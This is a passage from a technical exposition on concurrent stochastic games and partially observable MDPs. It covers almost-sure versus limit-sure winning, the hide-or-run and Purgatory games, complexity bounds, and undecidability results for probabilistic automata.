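In effect, the runner picks a random round in which to run, and the thrower tries to guess it. To keep the risk below $\varepsilon$ for every guess, the runner has to spread the choice over at least $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. To have no risk, the runner would have to give probability 0 to every round and to never running, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to 1.

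For the same reason, the wait has no bound. Against a thrower who only waits, a runner who accepts a risk of one in a thousand needs at least 500 rounds on average, and one who accepts a risk of one in a million needs at least 500,000. With a deadline of $k$ rounds, the highest probability of winning that the runner can guarantee is $k/(k+1)$.

Let $v$ be the value of the game when the runner is behind the hill. A runner who runs with probability $p$ gets $1-p$ against a throw and $p+(1-p)v$ against a wait. These are equal when $p=(1-v)/(2-v)$, which gives the value equation $v=1/(2-v)$, whose only solution is $v=1$. At that value $p=0$, so the runner hides forever and never wins against a thrower who always waits. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar, 2019) describes this as an obstacle for algorithms,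 because a sequence of ever better ways to leave a loop can have a limit that stays in the loop.

The thrower has a single strategy that gives every runner some chance of losing. Before the game she secretly tosses a fair coin. On heads she never throws, and on tails she throws with probability 1/2 in each round until the snowball is gone. A runner who never runs gets stuck if the coin landed heads, and a runner who might run in some round might get hit if it landed tails. She can produce the same behaviour without the secret coin by throwing in round $k$ with probability $1/(2^k+2)$ if she still has the snowball. This probability is 1/4 in the first round, 1/6 in the second and 1/10 in the third.

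To have a positive chance of winning against every runner strategy, the thrower needs infinite memory, because she has to count rounds forever. If she used only finite memory, the runner would face a finite MDP with value 1, since the runner can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 against any thrower. In a finite MDP some strategy attains the value, so the runner could win with probability 1. Even with infinite memory, the thrower's chance of winning is positive against each runner strategy but has no positive lower bound over all of them.

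### Why finite turn-based games have no such gap

If the thrower could see the runner's move before choosing, she would throw when the runner ran and wait otherwise, so the value would be 0. The runner would win for certain if he could see her move first. The two must choose at the same time for the game to have value 1 even though no strategy wins for the runner with probability one.

In a finite turn-based game with a parity objective, player 1 has an optimal strategy that is deterministic and positional. If the value of the game is 1, this strategy wins with probability 1.

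In the hide-or-run game, a positional strategy is given by the probability $\varepsilon$ of running, which can be any number from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many such strategies. For every positive $\varepsilon$, the strategy guarantees winning with probability $1-\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0$, the guaranteed probability drops to 0 because running is no longer in the strategy's support.

### Finding the two regions

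De Alfaro and colleagues give two algorithms for reachability, one computing the almost-sure region and the other the limit-sure region, both in time quadratic in the number of entries in the transition table. We can describe both as versions of the nested search for turn-based games, which grows a set $Y$ from the target inside the set $X$ of states not yet ruled out. They differ only in the test for adding a state to $Y$.

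| Mode | What player 1 needs for a state to join $Y$ |
| --- | --- |
| Sure | One move that leads into $Y$ whatever player 2 does |
| Almost-sure | A set of moves that never lead out of $X$ and that include, for each reply of player 2, at least one that may lead into $Y$ |
| Limit-sure | Ways of mixing moves that make the chance of entering $Y$ exceed the chance of leaving $X$ by any desired factor, whatever player 2 does |

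In the hide-or-run game, both searches begin with all three states in $X$. The state behind the hill enters $Y$ because hiding succeeds against a throw and running succeeds against a wait. Wet does not enter $Y$, so $X$ excludes it in the second round.

The almost-sure test now rules out running, because running may lead to Wet. Hiding makes no progress if the opponent waits, so the test removes the state behind the hill and leaves only Home. The limit-sure test still permits running. If the opponent throws, a player who runs with probability $\varepsilon$ is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times as likely to get home as to get wet. If the opponent waits, running is safe. The ratio grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, so the limit-sure test keeps the state.

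From an almost-surely winning state, player 1 can win by choosing uniformly at random among the moves that never lead out of the final $X$. In the snowball fight with the two windows, for example, neither throw leads out of $X$, so player 1 keeps flipping a fair coin to choose between them.

The limit-sure test seems to require calculating with probabilities, but an algorithm can carry it out by marking moves:

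- It marks every move of player 1 that cannot lead out of $X$.
- It marks every move of player 2 against which some marked move of player 1 may lead into $Y$.
- It marks every move of player 1 that can lead out of $X$ only against marked moves of player 2, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

The state passes if the algorithm has marked all of player 2's moves. In the state behind the hill, it marks hiding first, then throwing, then running, then waiting. Player 1 plays a move marked in the $i$-th repetition with probability $\varepsilon^i$ and divides the remaining probability equally among the moves marked at the start. If a reply makes a move of probability $\varepsilon^i$ dangerous, some move of probability at least about $\varepsilon^{i-1}$ makes progress against that reply. Progress is therefore roughly $1/\varepsilon$ times as likely as disaster.

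If the thrower had unlimited snowballs, hiding from a throw would only lead to another round. Hiding would make no progress against either of her moves, the algorithm would never mark running, and the state would fail the test. The value would be 0, because she could throw in every round.

Neither test uses the size of a transition probability. As in turn-based games, both regions depend only on which transitions are possible.

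### Getting home again and again

Now suppose the runner must return to the hill after each arrival at Home, and the thrower then gets a new snowball. The runner's Büchi objective is to reach Home infinitely often. If the runner uses the same $\varepsilon$ on every trip, a thrower who always throws hits the runner with probability $\varepsilon$ on each trip, so the runner eventually gets wet with probability 1.

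The risks therefore have to shrink. De Alfaro and Henzinger let the runner run with probability

$$\varepsilon_k = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^{1/2^{k+1}}$$

after $k$ visits home, which makes the probability of surviving all the trips at least $1-\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the runner runs with probability 0.051 per round on the first trip, 0.026 on the second and 0.013 on the third. Against a thrower who only waits, the eleventh trip takes about 19,000 rounds on average.

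The value of the objective of getting home infinitely often is 1 if the runner can use infinite memory but 0 with only finite memory, because the runner has to remember the number of trips. With finite memory, on each trip the runner either never runs while the thrower waits or runs at some predictable point with at least a fixed probability. The thrower can exploit either behavior to reduce the probability of getting home infinitely often to 0.

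The same paper by de Alfaro and Henzinger extended the almost-sure and limit-sure algorithms to all parity objectives by nesting further fixed points. Its proofs had gaps, which *Qualitative Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2008) filled for limit-sure winning. The 2008 paper's algorithm takes $O(n^{2m+2})$ time for a game of size $n$ with $2m$ priorities, and the paper shows that the problem is in both NP and co-NP. The standard recursive method for turn-based parity games sets aside the states from which player 1 cannot reach some goal and solves them as a smaller game. The paper could not reuse this method because, with simultaneous moves, these states no longer form a game of their own.

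Memory helps in a different way when the payoff is a long-run average. In an example by Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, both players choose heads or tails in each round. If both choose tails, player 1 receives 1 in every round from then on. If both choose heads, player 1 receives 1 for that round. If their choices differ, player 1 receives 0 for that round. Player 1 can get an average of at least $1-\varepsilon$ with probability 1 by playing tails with probability $\varepsilon$ in every round. Player 1 can also get an average of exactly 1 with probability 1 by playing tails less and less often, but this requires infinite memory.

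Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen prove that when the desired average is the highest reward in the game, and player 1 can almost surely get within $\varepsilon$ of it for every $\varepsilon > 0$, player 1 can almost surely get the average itself by using infinite memory. In the hide-or-run game, by contrast, player 1 can win with probability arbitrarily close to one, but no strategy wins with probability one, even with infinite memory.

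### The price of getting close

The patience of a positional strategy is 1 divided by the smallest positive probability it uses. In the hide-or-run game, a positional strategy with failure rate $\varepsilon$ has patience of about $1/\varepsilon$, and larger games can require far greater patience.

Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen showed this in 2009 with a game called Purgatory. In *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*, Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen describe it as a series of escape attempts. In each stage of an attempt, a guard secretly picks a number from 1 to $m$ and the escapee guesses it. After $N$ correct guesses in a row, the escapee is free. A guess that is too high loses the game, and one that is too low ends the attempt, so the escapee starts again at the first stage.

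With $N=1$ and $m=2$, this is the hide-or-run game. Guessing 1 means hiding and guessing 2 means running, while the guard throws by choosing 1 and waits by choosing 2. The value is 1 for every $N$ and $m$.

Several stages are much harder than one, as the case $m=2$ shows. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the probability that the escapee guesses 2 at stage $i$, and suppose the guard picks 1 at the first stage and 2 at all later ones. In each attempt the escapee loses with probability $\varepsilon_1$ and escapes with probability about $\varepsilon_2\varepsilon_3\cdots\varepsilon_N$. So $\varepsilon_1$ must be much smaller than this product, and likewise each later $\varepsilon_i$ must be much smaller than the product of those after it. If the last stage uses $\varepsilon$, the stages before it, counting backwards, need about $\varepsilon^2$, $\varepsilon^4$, $\varepsilon^8$ and so on. The exponent doubles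 with each additional stage, so the patience is doubly exponential in $N$.

With five stages and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the escapee gets out with probability of about 0.99 against any guard by using these probabilities:

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of guessing 2 | $10^{-32}$ | $10^{-16}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-2}$ |

If the guard always picks 2, an attempt succeeds only when the escapee guesses 2 five times in a row, which has probability $10^{-62}$. At a billion attempts per second, the escape would take about $3\times10^{45}$ years on average.

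Accepting a lower chance of escape doesn't reduce the required patience much. For large enough $N$, a positional strategy needs a patience of at least $2^{m^{N/3}}$ even to escape with probability $4m^{-N/2}$. For $m=2$ and $N=30$, these expressions are about $10^{308}$ and 0.0001.

Strategies with memory cannot avoid the delay either. *Reachability for Branching Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Etessami, Martinov and colleagues, 2019) cites a result that value iteration may need doubly exponentially many updates to get any useful approximation, even when the value is 1. Because $k$ updates correspond to $k$ rounds of play, player 1 can guarantee only a tiny probability of winning such a game in any realistic time.

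Winning with probability one, when possible, is less demanding than getting close to it. The almost-sure strategy for reachability chooses uniformly among at most $m$ moves, so its patience is at most $m$.

In Purgatory only the escapee needs such tiny probabilities, because the guard cannot hold the value below 1 and so all her strategies are equally good. Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen define a variant, the Purgatory Duel, in which a fair coin decides before each attempt which player is the escapee. If the attempts go on forever, the player with the safety objective wins. Both players need doubly exponential patience to play nearly optimally in this game, although the safety player, unlike the escapee in Purgatory, has an optimal positional strategy.

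### Approximating the value

These tiny probabilities made it hard to determine the computational complexity of approximating the value. The obvious proof that an approximation is correct is a pair of near-optimal strategies, one for each player, but writing out their probabilities can take exponentially many digits. A 2004 paper claimed that deciding whether the value lies above or below a threshold by a fixed margin is in NP and co-NP, but Etessami and Yannakakis found in 2008 that its proof was wrong.

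Frederiksen and Miltersen shortened the descriptions of the strategies in 2013 by writing the probabilities as floating-point numbers. Checking the strategies still required an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that answers any question in NP in one step. *Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-discounted and Parity Objectives* (2024) extended this result from reachability to parity objectives.

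In November 2026, *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* removed the oracle by representing each number as a sum of signed powers of two. For example, $2^{-1}-2^{-2^n}$ has $2^n-1$ significant binary digits but only two terms, and its exponents are short. A verifier can add, multiply and compare such numbers exactly in polynomial time.

The proof of an approximation consists of a strategy for each player and lower and upper bounds on what the strategy achieves from every state. The verifier takes a discounted game whose discount factor is so close to 1 that its values nearly equal those of the original game, and applies one update of value iteration to the bounds. If no lower bound falls and no upper bound rises, the true values lie between them. The hard part was showing that suitable bounds always have a short representation.

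The approximation problem is in TFNP, the class of problems that always have a solution and whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Deciding whether the value is above or below a threshold by a given margin is now known to be in both NP and co-NP, including for parity objectives.

Soleymani and Farina's quasi-polynomial algorithm for discounted games is no longer quasi-polynomial here. Its running time grows with the logarithm of $1/\gamma$, which can be exponential when the discount factor $1-\gamma$ has to be this close to 1.

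Comparing the value exactly with a threshold is harder still. In a turn-based game with rational probabilities, the reachability values are rational, but with simultaneous moves they can be irrational. Suppose the runner has probability 1/2 of freezing and losing each time the runner hides and the thrower waits. The value then satisfies $v = 1/(2-v/2)$, so $v=2-\sqrt2\approx 0.586$.

*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* also uses simultaneous moves to multiply, building a state whose value differs from 1/2 by an amount proportional to the product of two other states' differences from 1/2. Repeated squaring then produces values doubly exponentially close to 1/2. By combining such states, a small game can encode an integer with exponentially many digits, and the game's value is at least 1/2 exactly when that integer is positive. This works even when the game itself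 involves no chance, each player has two moves and every play ends.

Deciding whether the value is at least 1/2 is therefore at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem not known to be in NP. Deciding whether the value is exactly 1 takes quadratic time.

### Infinitely many states

In a game with infinitely many states, the same gap can occur with a single player. Suppose a gambler starts at state 1. At each state $n$ the gambler can go on to state $n+1$ or make a final bet, which leads to Goal with probability $1-1/2^n$ and to Trap otherwise. The value is 1 because the gambler can make the risk as small as desired by betting late enough. But no strategy wins with probability 1, since a gambler who never bets never reaches Goal, and one who might bet at some state might lose there.

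A finite version of this MDP would have a best state at which to bet, but here the next state is always better. Still, 20 states are enough to reduce the risk of losing to one in a million. Reaching the same risk in the hide-or-run game takes hundreds of thousands of rounds.

*On Strong Determinacy of Countable Stochastic Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2017) proves that turn-based games with countably many states are qualitatively determined for all Borel objectives, a very large class that includes the parity objectives. This means that either player 1 has a strategy that wins with probability 1, or player 2 has a single strategy that makes every strategy of player 1 fail with positive probability. The hide-or-run game, which is finite but has simultaneous moves, also has this property, and the thrower's secret coin is player 2's winning strategy.

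The corresponding statement can fail for probabilities between 0 and 1. Kiefer and colleagues show that in some Büchi games player 1 cannot guarantee a winning probability of at least 1/2, and player 2 cannot guarantee that it stays below 1/2. Such a game has value 1/2. Player 1 can guarantee a winning probability arbitrarily close to 1/2 from below, and player 2 can bound it arbitrarily close to 1/2 from above, but neither can do better.

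Winning with probability one can also require less memory than meeting a lower threshold. If every state has finitely many successors, the winner of an almost-sure reachability or Büchi game has a deterministic positional strategy. To reach the target with probability at least 1/2, for example, player 1 may need infinite memory. When states can have infinitely many successors, even almost-sure reachability may require infinite memory.

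### Branching games and recursive programs

Some infinite games with simultaneous moves still have fast algorithms. In a branching concurrent game, a population contains entities of several types. For each entity, the two players choose moves at the same time, and these moves and chance determine its offspring. Etessami and colleagues suggest modelling cancer this way, with one player choosing the treatment and the other representing whatever the doctor cannot control. The objective is to produce, or to prevent, an entity of a target type, such as a malignant cell.

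Polynomial-time algorithms exist for both almost-sure and limit-sure reachability in concurrent games played on a population of typed entities. The two differ in these games because they already differ in finite concurrent games, the special case where the population always consists of one entity. If the game has only one player, or if only one player controls each type, a player who has value 1 can win with probability 1. When the value is between 0 and 1, however, even a single player may have no strategy that attains it.

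The choice of objective matters more here than in finite games. If player 1 wants the population to die out, deciding whether this can happen with probability 1 is at least as hard as computing the values of simple stochastic games, even when the players never move at the same time. With simultaneous moves, it is at least as hard as the square-root problem.

Consider an MDP that models a recursive program whose procedures can call one another and each have one exit. Even with only one player, the value of a reachability objective can be 1 when no strategy wins with probability 1. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the player can reach the target almost surely, but Etessami and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody knew whether any algorithm could decide whether the player can reach it limit-surely.

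## Hidden information: decidable guarantees and undecidable values

In all the games so far, the players see the current state. If they have to infer it from signals, no algorithm can compute or approximate the value of every game, even with only one player. An algorithm can still decide whether a single player can reach a target with probability one.

### Signals and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the player receives a signal after each move instead of seeing the state. A strategy picks the next move from the past moves and signals. The player knows the model, and can therefore keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible current states. If the belief is $b$ and the player makes move $a$ and receives signal $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

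$$b'(q')\ \propto\ \sum_q b(q)\,P(o,q'\mid q,a),$$

where $P(o,q'\mid q,a)$ is the probability that move $a$ in state $q$ produces signal $o$ and leads to state $q'$.

Suppose a player faces two doors. One leads to Goal and the other to Trap, and both arrangements are equally likely. The player can open a door or listen for a signal, which points to the Goal door with probability 0.8. Each signal changes the odds by a factor of 4. If the player listens until one door has ten more signals than the other, which takes about 17 signals on average, the probability of opening the wrong door is below one in a million. Waiting for a larger lead can make this probability arbitrarily small, so the value is 1.

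But no strategy wins with probability one. Every finite sequence of signals is possible under both arrangements, so any door the player opens may be the wrong one, and a player who never opens a door never reaches Goal. With hidden information, therefore, limit-sure winning does not imply almost-sure winning, even in a finite game without an opponent.

### The threshold problem

If the signals carry no information, a deterministic strategy is just a fixed sequence of moves. Michael Rabin introduced this case in 1963 as the probabilistic automaton, a machine that changes state at random after reading each letter of a word and accepts the word if the machine ends in an accepting state. The letters are the moves, and the player looks for a word that the automaton accepts with high probability.

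Azaria Paz proved in 1971 that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic automaton, whether it accepts some word with at least a given probability. Fijalkow gives a short proof in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (2017). The proof starts with an automaton that reads binary digits. At each digit, the automaton reads on with probability 1/2 and otherwise makes its final decision, accepting if the digit is 1 and rejecting if it is 0. It accepts the word $a_1\dots a_n$ with probability $\sum_i a_i/2^i$, so it accepts 101 with probability $1/2+1/8=0.625$.

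The proof uses a puzzle that Emil Post showed to be undecidable. We have a few types of tile, each with one binary string on its top half and another on its bottom half, and as many copies of each as we like. The puzzle is to decide whether we can lay tiles in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same string. With the tiles 1/101, 10/00 and 011/11, we can do this by laying the first, third, second and third, which spells 101110011 on both halves.

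Now let the letters be tiles. With probability 1/2 the automaton reads the top string, which it accepts with some probability $t$. Otherwise it reads the bottom string, whose acceptance probability is $u$, and reverses the decision. The total acceptance probability is

$$p=\tfrac12 t+\tfrac12(1-u),$$

which is 1/2 exactly when the two strings match, apart from a technicality about final zeros. A larger automaton runs two independent copies and accepts if the first accepts and the second rejects. Its acceptance probability is $p(1-p)$, which reaches 1/4 only when $p=1/2$. The single tile 1/101, for example, gives $p=0.4375$ and $p(1-p)\approx 0.246$. An algorithm that could tell whether some word reaches the threshold 1/4 would therefore solve every tile puzzle.

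The construction works because a belief can store unlimited information. An automaton has finitely many states, but the probabilities in the belief can have arbitrarily many digits, enough to encode the whole sequence of tiles.

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) extends the result to planning and POMDPs. Limiting the number of states does little to make the problem decidable. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) constructs a single automaton with seven states and five letters for which the threshold problem is undecidable when only the starting distribution varies.

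### Value 1 is undecidable too

Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj proved in 2010 that it is also undecidable whether the value is 1. Their proof uses the following game, in which the player receives no signals and $x$ is a fixed probability.

| State | *Check* | *Hold* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Left or Right with probability 0.5 each | Start |
| Left | Goal | Left with probability $x$, otherwise Start |
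| Right | Trap | Right with probability $1-x$, otherwise Start |

Checking twice wins with probability 1/2. If $x=0.6$, the player can do better by checking once, holding 20 times and repeating this cycle. After the 20 holds, play has usually returned to Start, and the next check begins a new attempt. But if play hasn't returned, it is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, times as likely to be in Left as in Right. The player therefore wins with probability about 0.9997, after about 55,000 attempts on average. Holding more times in each cycle brings the probability as close to 1 as desired, so the value is 1.

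If $x=0.5$, holding favours neither side and the value is 1/2. The value jumps from 1/2 to 1 as soon as $x$ exceeds 1/2, although the graph stays the same. With full information, the almost-sure and limit-sure regions can change only if the support changes.

To prove undecidability, Gimbert and Oualhadj replace each hold with a run of another automaton on a word that the player chooses. If that automaton accepts the word with probability $x$, play stays in Left with probability $x$ and in Right with probability $1-x$, as before. The new game has value 1 if the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2, and value at most 1/2 otherwise. Whether such a word exists is undecidable, so no algorithm can distinguish games of value 1 from games of value at most 1/2.

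It follows that no algorithm can approximate the value of every POMDP to within, say, 0.2. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton had already proved in 1989 that approximation is impossible. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) that discounted payoffs are an exception. Value iteration can approximate them to any precision, because rewards far in the future contribute very little to the total.

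Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj (2011) report in *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* that the value 1 problem stays undecidable even when only one transition in the automaton is random. *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (2014) places the problem at the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so being able to tell whether any given program halts would not be enough to solve it.

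Looking only for answers that hold whatever the probabilities are does not make the problem decidable. *Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (2017) shows that no algorithm can separate the graphs that have value 1 for every choice of positive probabilities from those that have it for none.

### Tracking the possible states

Almost-sure reachability stays decidable because it doesn't depend on the exact belief. If the player has belief $b$ and uses strategy $\sigma$, the probability of winning is a weighted average over the possible states:

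$$\Pr\nolimits_b^{\sigma}(W)=\sum_q b(q)\,\Pr\nolimits_q^{\sigma}(W).$$

This average is 1 exactly when $\Pr_q^\sigma(W)=1$ for every state $q$ with $b(q)>0$. The player therefore only needs to know the belief support, the set of states with positive probability. A game with $n$ states has at most $2^n-1$ supports but can have infinitely many beliefs. However, a winning probability close to 1 depends on the weights $b(q)$. In the game with noisy signals, a player who is 99.9999% sure of the right door has the same support as one who has heard nothing.

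Suppose a different sensor replaces the noisy one at the two doors. It is silent 99% of the time but always right when it gives a signal. L is the state in which the left door leads to Goal, and R is the state in which the right door does. The supports change as follows.

| Support | Open left | Open right | Listen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {L, R} | {Goal} or {Trap} | {Goal} or {Trap} | {L, R}, {L} or {R} |
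| {L} | {Goal} | {Trap} | {L} |
| {R} | {Trap} | {Goal} | {R} |

This is a finite MDP whose states are supports. The nested search from the fully observed case first removes {Trap} and then every move that might lead there. At {L, R}, the only remaining move is to listen, which can lead to {L} or {R}, where the player knows which door to open. The search keeps every support except {Trap}, so the player wins almost surely by listening until a signal comes, which takes 100 attempts on average.

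With the noisy sensor, listening at {L, R} always leads back to {L, R}. Once the search has removed the two risky moves, no path to Goal remains, so it rejects {L, R}. A sensor that is usually silent but never wrong gives a probability-one guarantee, but the noisy sensor would not give one even if its accuracy rose from 80% to 99.99%.

The search needs a refinement because a player may not be able to tell when play has reached the target. Suppose a player without signals tosses a coin at state $q$ until it lands heads and play moves to Goal. From the first toss on, the support is {q, Goal}, never {Goal} alone, but the player still wins almost surely. The algorithm therefore searches over pairs of a state and a support. It keeps a support only if, from every state in it, the player has some chance of reaching the target using moves that never lead to a removed support.

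*Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) proves that choosing at random among these permitted moves wins from every support the algorithm keeps. As with full information, the player can keep trying until an attempt succeeds, whatever the transition probabilities, but this can take a very long time. The paper gives an upper bound on the expected time that is exponential in the number of pairs, and the number of pairs is itself exponential in the number of states.

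*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) uses the same finite abstraction for the goal of reaching a target almost surely and never entering a bad state. This problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Qualitative questions that are undecidable

*Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) describes how to reduce almost-sure Büchi objectives to almost-sure reachability by giving play a small chance of moving to a new final state at each visit to a Büchi target. Play reaches the final state with probability one exactly when it would otherwise visit the Büchi targets infinitely often with probability one.

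Whether a player can win a Büchi objective with positive probability is undecidable, although this too is a qualitative question. Any probabilistic automaton can be turned into a game in which the player submits one word after another. Play visits a target and starts again if the automaton accepts the word, and falls into Trap if it rejects. When the automaton has value 1, the player can make the risk of rejection shrink fast enough, as in the runner's repeated trips home, to have a positive chance of visiting the target infinitely often. When the value is below 1, the risk on each word never drops below some fixed positive level, so play eventually falls into Trap if the player keeps submitting words. The player can therefore win with positive probability exactly when the automaton has value 1.

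The co-Büchi objective, which requires play to visit bad states only finitely often, is undecidable in the almost-sure mode. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) use a small example to show that belief supports don't determine whether the objective holds. Suppose play starts at $q_0$, can stay there or move to $q_1$ at each step, and stays at $q_1$ once there. With no signals, the support is {$q_0$, $q_1$} from the first step on. Swapping the roles of the two states gives the same support from the first step on, but play now settles in $q_0$. If $q_1$ is the bad state, the objective fails in the original system and holds in the swapped one, so no single priority for this support is right for both.

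Pairs of states and supports would distinguish these two systems, but they don't solve the problem in general. A player may need infinite memory to make the risk of further visits to bad states shrink fast enough, and whether the risk can shrink that fast depends on the exact probabilities.

For a single player with signals, the results are:

| Objective | Positive | Almost-sure | Limit-sure | Value above a threshold |
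| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Reachability | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Büchi | Undecidable | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Co-Büchi | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Parity | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Safety is the easiest objective here, as it is with full information. Almost-sure and limit-sure winning still coincide. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues report that an algorithm can approximate the safety value of any POMDP, although comparing that value exactly with a threshold is undecidable.

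### Restrictions that restore decidability

Limiting the player to finite memory makes some of these problems decidable. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) shows that, for parity objectives, deciding whether some finite-memory strategy wins almost surely is EXPTIME-complete. The limit-sure and threshold questions remain undecidable with finite memory, because the player may need more and more memory to get closer to the value. If the amount of memory is fixed in advance, even limit-sure reachability becomes decidable, and *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) proves that the problem is NP-complete.

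Other restrictions apply to the game, such as requiring a POMDP to be revealing. In a revealing POMDP, each time play visits a state, the player has a positive chance of learning which state it is. This keeps the player's uncertainty from building up without limit. The two doors with the sensor that is never wrong are an example. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revealing POMDPs* that almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide in these POMDPs for all parity objectives. They also give an exponential-time algorithm that approximates the value, and show that an optimal strategy always exists.

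Belly and colleagues compared their exact algorithm for revealing POMDPs with three standard reinforcement learning methods on a variant of the two-door problem. None of the three methods matched the algorithm, even though they received the current belief support. But each trained for only 10,000 steps with default parameter values, so longer training might close the gap.

The noisy version of the two doors is not revealing, but it belongs to the class of posterior-deterministic POMDPs, which Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2026. In these POMDPs, the current state, the move and the signal together determine the next state. A player who learns the state therefore never loses track of it, and the number of states in the support never grows. The class includes problems in which the player sees everything except which of several known MDPs is the true one, as when a doctor is unsure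 which model of a disease fits a patient. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the reachability value of every posterior-deterministic POMDP to any precision.

Their algorithm explores the possible beliefs and keeps lower and upper bounds on the value. It relies on a version of end components for supports. If the player stays in such a component, either the player can eventually use the signals to distinguish the states that behave differently, with as much confidence as desired, or only finitely many beliefs can occur. The game with *Check* and *Hold* is outside this class because the first check leads to Left or Right without any signal to tell them apart.

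A 2011 paper by Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj identifies leaktight automata, a class of probabilistic automata in which probability cannot slowly leak between certain parts of the machine. An algorithm can decide whether a leaktight automaton has value 1 using polynomial memory. *Deciding the value 1 problem for probabilistic leaktight automata* (2015) reports that on other automata, the algorithm's positive answers are still correct but its negative answers may be wrong.

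### Two players with signals

An opponent who sees everything adds little difficulty to almost-sure reachability. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) solves this case in exponential time for both reachability and Büchi objectives. Assuming such an opponent is also the cautious choice when designing a controller, because a strategy that wins against a fully informed opponent also wins against a less informed one. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Majumdar (2012), in *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games*, show that the same methods apply to a controller that sees the whole state through sensors with known error rates.

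The problem is harder when both players have private signals. Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, prove that exactly one of three cases then holds for a reachability objective:

- Player 1 wins almost surely.
- Player 2 surely keeps play away from the target.
- Each player has a strategy that wins with positive probability against every strategy of the other.

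To find out whether player 2 can surely avoid the target, the algorithm searches for a collection of her belief supports, none containing a target state, that she can stay within no matter what signals she receives. This search takes exponential time. If she has no such strategy, player 1 can win with positive probability by choosing every move at random.

Deciding whether player 1 wins almost surely takes doubly exponential time. Player 1 must avoid every support that contains a state from which player 2 surely wins. This rules out some of player 1's moves, which may give player 2 a positive chance of winning from other supports. Player 1 must then avoid those too, and so on. Player 2 cannot see player 1's signals, so she must consider which supports player 1 might have, and there are doubly exponentially many sets of supports.

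In the proof, player 2 plays at random for a while, then secretly guesses player 1's support and switches permanently to a strategy that has a chance of winning if the guess is right. The thrower's secret coin toss in the hide-or-run game is a simple guess of this kind. *Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals*, a later paper by the same authors, extends the results to Büchi objectives and proves that the doubly exponential bound cannot be improved in general.

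These algorithms assume that players can randomise and remember which moves they made. Chatterjee and Doyen show that strategies based only on belief supports can fail otherwise. In a version of their example, player 2 secretly chooses between states $q_1$ and $q_2$, and player 1 receives no signals. Move $a$ reaches the target from $q_1$ and does nothing at $q_2$, while move $b$ does the reverse. Player 1's support is $\{q_1, q_2\}$ until the target is reached, so a deterministic strategy based only on this support must repeat the same move forever. Player 2 can defeat it by choosing the state where that move does nothing. Alternating between $a$ and $b$ wins for certain, but player 1 must remember which move came last.

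The same difficulty arises if player 1 can randomise but never learns which move the random device picked. Chatterjee and Doyen prove that finding an almost-sure strategy in this setting is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to finding a deterministic one. When both players have partial information, a winning strategy may then need more memory than any fixed tower of exponentials, such as $2^{2^{2^n}}$. This refuted the claim in *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information* (2009) of a doubly exponential algorithm for this setting based on belief supports.

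Finite memory is always enough for such strategies, but nobody has found a computable bound on how much, and the decision problem is still open. The same problem arises in *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026), where Latha, Reji and colleagues study POMDPs whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within given ranges. They treat the unknown probabilities as an opponent's choices and prove that the resulting problems are equivalent to two-player games with signals. If the opponent sees the state, deciding almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-complete and limit-sure reachability is undecidable. If the opponent has only partial information and the player's strategy cannot depend on the player's own past random choices, it is unknown whether almost-sure reachability is decidable.

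## Optimising payoff subject to a probability-one guarantee

Designers usually want both a guarantee and a high payoff. A natural method is to compute the almost-sure winning region, delete every move that might leave it, and then maximise the payoff using the remaining moves. This method is exact for safety objectives, but it can fail when the player must also make progress towards a goal.

### Deleting unsafe moves

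Suppose a machine overheats when it runs fast for too long.

| State | Available moves |
| --- | --- |
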